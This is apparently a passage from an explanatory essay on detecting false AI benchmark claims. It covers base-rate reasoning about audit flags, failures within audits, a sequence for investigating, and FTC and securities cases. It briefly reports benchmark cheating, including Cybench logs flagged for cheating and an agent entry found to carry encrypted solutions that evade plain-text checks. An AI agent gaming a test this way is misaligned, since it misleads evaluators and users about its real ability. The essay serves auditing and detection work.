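Suspicious likes and stars aren't in the table because they have no bearing on whether a score is right.

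Benchmark versions are easy to overlook. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents. Scores rose by up to 12 points after the auditors fixed the defects and released version 2.1, so two honest people could publish very different scores for the same agent if they used different versions. Switching agent programs while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points.

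Reviewers also need a way to record missing evidence, so that withheld records don't count as a pass. INSPECT-SR includes "unclear" as an answer, and a benchmark checklist should too.

### How far a flag should raise suspicion

Suppose 5% of published claims are false, and a check catches 60% of the false claims but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Among 1,000 claims, the check flags 30 of the 50 false claims and about 48 of the 950 honest ones. About 39% of the roughly 78 flagged claims are therefore false. Someone who accused every flagged developer would be wrong more often than right, even though the check's false-positive rate is only 5%.

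The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of false claims for each honest one:

odds after a flag = odds before × (power / false-positive rate).

Here the odds that a claim is false are 5 to 95 before the check, and a flag multiplies them by 60/5 = 12. A second flag, from an equally accurate check that is independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 12 again and raises the probability that the claim is false to 88%. If the second check raises no flag, the probability falls to 21%. But requiring both flags would catch only 36% of false claims.

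Two checks are independent if an honest claim that fails one is no more likely than other honest claims to fail the other, and the same holds for false claims. Checks that share data or assumptions often aren't independent. GRIM and mlscorecheck both use the number of questions, so an honest score could fail both if the developer left out some questions without saying so. An honest claim could also fail two contamination tests if both use the same unusually difficult comparison texts.

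In the last column of the next table, the second check also flags half of the honest claims and 80% of the false claims that the first check flagged. The second flag then multiplies the odds that a claim is false by only 1.6.

| Share of all claims that are false | False after one flag | False after two independent flags | False after two overlapping flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 59% | 16% |
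| 5% | 39% | 88% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% | 97% | 83% |

Nobody knows which row applies to benchmark claims. Even on Cybench, estimates of cheating ranged from 0.3% of logs to 37.1% of passes, the latter from Kouremetis and colleagues, though the studies used different definitions and setups. In medicine, Wilkinson and colleagues cite Carlisle's estimate that 26% of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* were problematic. At that rate, one flag from the check above would make a problem 81% likely. An investigator should therefore give the result for several plausible base rates.

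Running many checks also makes false alarms more likely. If 21 independent checks each flag 5% of honest claims, 66% of honest claims will get at least one flag. Mentioning only the failed checks is selective reporting, so investigators should list every check they ran. INSPECT-SR does not convert the number of failed checks into a grade, and the risk of false alarms is a good reason not to.

### When the audit is at fault

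These calculations assume that the check works as described. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded what went wrong in an audit of their own. They edited questions from five safety benchmarks and measured how the scores of two small open models changed. A change in formatting should make little difference, while a change in what the question tests often should. They name five kinds of failure:

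- edits that never arrive: on two benchmarks, one kind of edit didn't reach the text that the scoring program used, so the audit compared identical questions;
- unreadable answers: a program could extract only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong;
- unfaithful scoring: a program treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct one, so a model that nearly always preferred stereotypes scored 0.99 and looked very fair;
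- broken pairing: the error bars treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated;
- a misread metric: on one bias test, a fair model shouldn't change its answer when the people described change, but the audit's formula rewarded change.

The researchers introduced one of these bugs while fixing another. The new scoring program looked for two words among the model's 50 most likely words and usually found neither. It then used a default answer, so changes to formatting and wording appeared to have no effect. Changing what a question tests did appear to have an effect, but this was an artefact of the answer labels. The researchers noticed the bug only when they looked at the underlying probabilities.

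Li and colleagues then applied six requirements to their ten combinations of model and benchmark. Three were ineligible for the analysis, three relied on scoring programs that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical requirement and two were exploratory. None reached confirmatory status, and none could have, because two of the six requirements were only proposals that no result could yet meet. As they say, this isn't evidence that the benchmarks are bad. One case study also can't show how common such bugs are, though the contamination audits that were right only 60% of the time suggest that the problems in this audit weren't unusual.

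Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a history of their own errors. For each bug, they would list an identifier, how and when someone found it, which results it affected, what readers would have seen, whether a repair introduced it, the fix, the results before and after the fix, and anything still unresolved. Anyone who publicly flags a developer should publish the same kind of history.

### Once developers know the checks

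A dishonest developer can run any public check before publishing and adjust the numbers until they pass. Language models also make it easier to invent supporting records. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements in *Auditing the Audit* have no provisions against such gaming.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions in its program. A plain-text search for the answers would have found nothing. The Terminal-Bench team runs automatic checks for misconfigured entries but also relies on the community to find cheating afterwards.

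Wilkinson and colleagues considered whether fraudsters could use INSPECT-SR to make better forgeries. They expect the tool to detect and deter many more fake trials than it helps create, because many fabricators have probably assumed that nobody would check. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements and call for research.

Openness also helps honest developers find their own mistakes before publication. In the earlier example, suppose half of the dishonest developers whom the check would have caught learn to pass it, so its power falls from 60% to 30%. If nothing else changes, the share of flagged claims that are false falls from 39% to 24%. But if honest developers also use the check to correct their errors, and its false-positive rate falls from 5% to 1%, that share rises to 61%, even though the check catches half as many false claims as before.

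Secret checks have a worse drawback, because the accused can't examine them. Investigators can publish the method and keep secret only the details a cheat would need, such as which records they will re-run or which new questions they will ask. This works well for random samples of transcripts, since publishing the sampling rule gives away very little, but publishing GRIM gives away almost everything needed to pass it.

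### A fair sequence

An investigator who finds a flag could proceed in five steps:

1. Recompute. Save copies of the evidence, since web pages and interfaces change, and have a second person repeat the calculation from the original sources.
2. Ask the developer privately. A neutral question works best, for example: "How many runs does this score average, and did each include all 500 problems?"
3. Allow time for a reply. Two weeks is reasonable for a simple question, though a developer may need longer to search its logs. If users are in danger, as with malware, the warning should come first.
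4. Publish the evidence. This includes the data, code and assumptions, the checks that the claim passed, and the developer's reply.
5. Correct or withdraw. A developer that made a mistake should correct the score everywhere it appears. An investigator who made one should withdraw the flag just as visibly.

A developer's silence doesn't prove misconduct. Brown and Heathers received fewer than half of the datasets they requested, and many researchers who ignore such requests are probably just busy or disorganised. If a developer doesn't reply, the investigator can report the question as open and grade the claim on the other evidence.

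The published report should describe the fault in the score and leave out guesses about motive. Others can check a claim like "The stored marks give 71.2%, not the announced 76.2%", whereas "The developer faked its results" requires evidence of what people knew and intended. For example, the score from OpenBlock's earlier Terminal-Bench entry had to be removed because the company had changed the tasks' time limits. OpenBlock said it hadn't known that this was cheating and soon resubmitted, but the original result was invalid whether or not that was true.

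Readers can apply the medical grades in the meantime. When comparing models, they could leave out scores that raise serious concerns, and rank the models both with and without scores that raise some concerns.

### What journals and leaderboards can do

Journals can ask for code and per-item records before they publish, and can later correct or retract an article. Retraction can change practice, but it can take years. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed a recommendation on the Fetal Pillow, a childbirth device, after a trial was retracted. They also cite a study of 847 systematic reviews that had included retracted trials. Removing those trials reversed the direction of the effect in just over 8% of the combined analyses. A version of INSPECT-SR for journal editors is in preparation and could catch some problems before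 publication.

Most benchmark claims appear in launch posts and preprints, where no editor has to approve them. Preprint servers don't usually investigate results, but they let authors post a corrected version while the old one stays visible, so corrections can be quick if the authors cooperate, as happened with Soofi S.

Leaderboard operators can act against an entry without proving intent, because they need only show that it broke their rules. Terminal-Bench removed OB-1 over the encrypted solutions, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. Operators can also require evidence in advance, such as the audit trail Ganhotra proposes. However, they control only their own leaderboard, so a developer can keep advertising a score after its removal.

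### False performance claims and the law

The closest legal case to a false benchmark claim concerns Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text. The company advertised it as "98 percent" accurate, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, according to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC alleged that the company had trained or tuned the program to classify only academic writing. A program can be accurate on the kind of text it was trained on and still do little better than guessing on other text, so the case didn't depend on anyone having invented the 98%.

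The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about the product's effectiveness when it makes the claim, and must keep that evidence. It must also notify customers and file yearly compliance reports. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. CyberScoop notes that Workado didn't formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

In another case, the FTC checked a company's claim against public test results, much as an outside investigator would. IntelliVision claimed its facial recognition software had "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market", but an algorithm it submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests such software, wasn't among the 100 best. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) adds that the company claimed to have trained on millions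 of faces but had used images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of them. A 20-year order now requires IntelliVision to support its claims with objective testing and to record the methods and results.

The FTC's approach suits benchmark claims because it requires the company to hold evidence for its number. An outsider would struggle to prove fabrication, but a developer that can't produce any records of a run has no evidence for its score. Enforcement depends on the agency's priorities. State of AI's *AI-Washing Liability* reports that the FTC vacated an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, in December 2025. The agency has continued to bring other cases, and in August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI marketing service.

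Investors can sue when a company misleads them. The consulting firm CRA (2026) counted 87 US securities class actions between 2021 and early 2026 over allegedly false or misleading statements about AI, including nine in 2023, 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also brings fraud cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* explains that the agency is applying established law on false statements about a company's core technology, with no special rules for AI.

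Courts distinguish general enthusiasm from specific, testable claims, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Washing Lawsuits Expand the Boundaries of Securities Fraud Risk*. "Our most capable model yet" would probably count as enthusiasm, while "76.2% on SWE-bench Verified" is specific. Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, gives the example of Sema4 in *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI Washing*. A court allowed a lawsuit to proceed over "state-of-the-art AI" in a health platform that allegedly didn't exist or lacked the advertised abilities, but that ruling doesn't establish that the company lied.

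Recent lawsuits also concern what companies left out. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026) describes a shareholder's complaint of 2 October 2026 against Alphabet, Google's parent company. The shareholder alleges that Alphabet promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and spoke of "great improvements" without disclosing disappointing training results. No court has tested the allegation. A similar argument could apply to a developer that publishes its best benchmark scores and hides the rest, but investors would have to show that the omission made the developer's statements misleading and mattered to them.

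That is harder to show for one score among dozens than for a delayed flagship product. A developer that gives its model away and has no outside investors has even less to fear from either kind of law, and removal from a leaderboard may be the only practical sanction against it.
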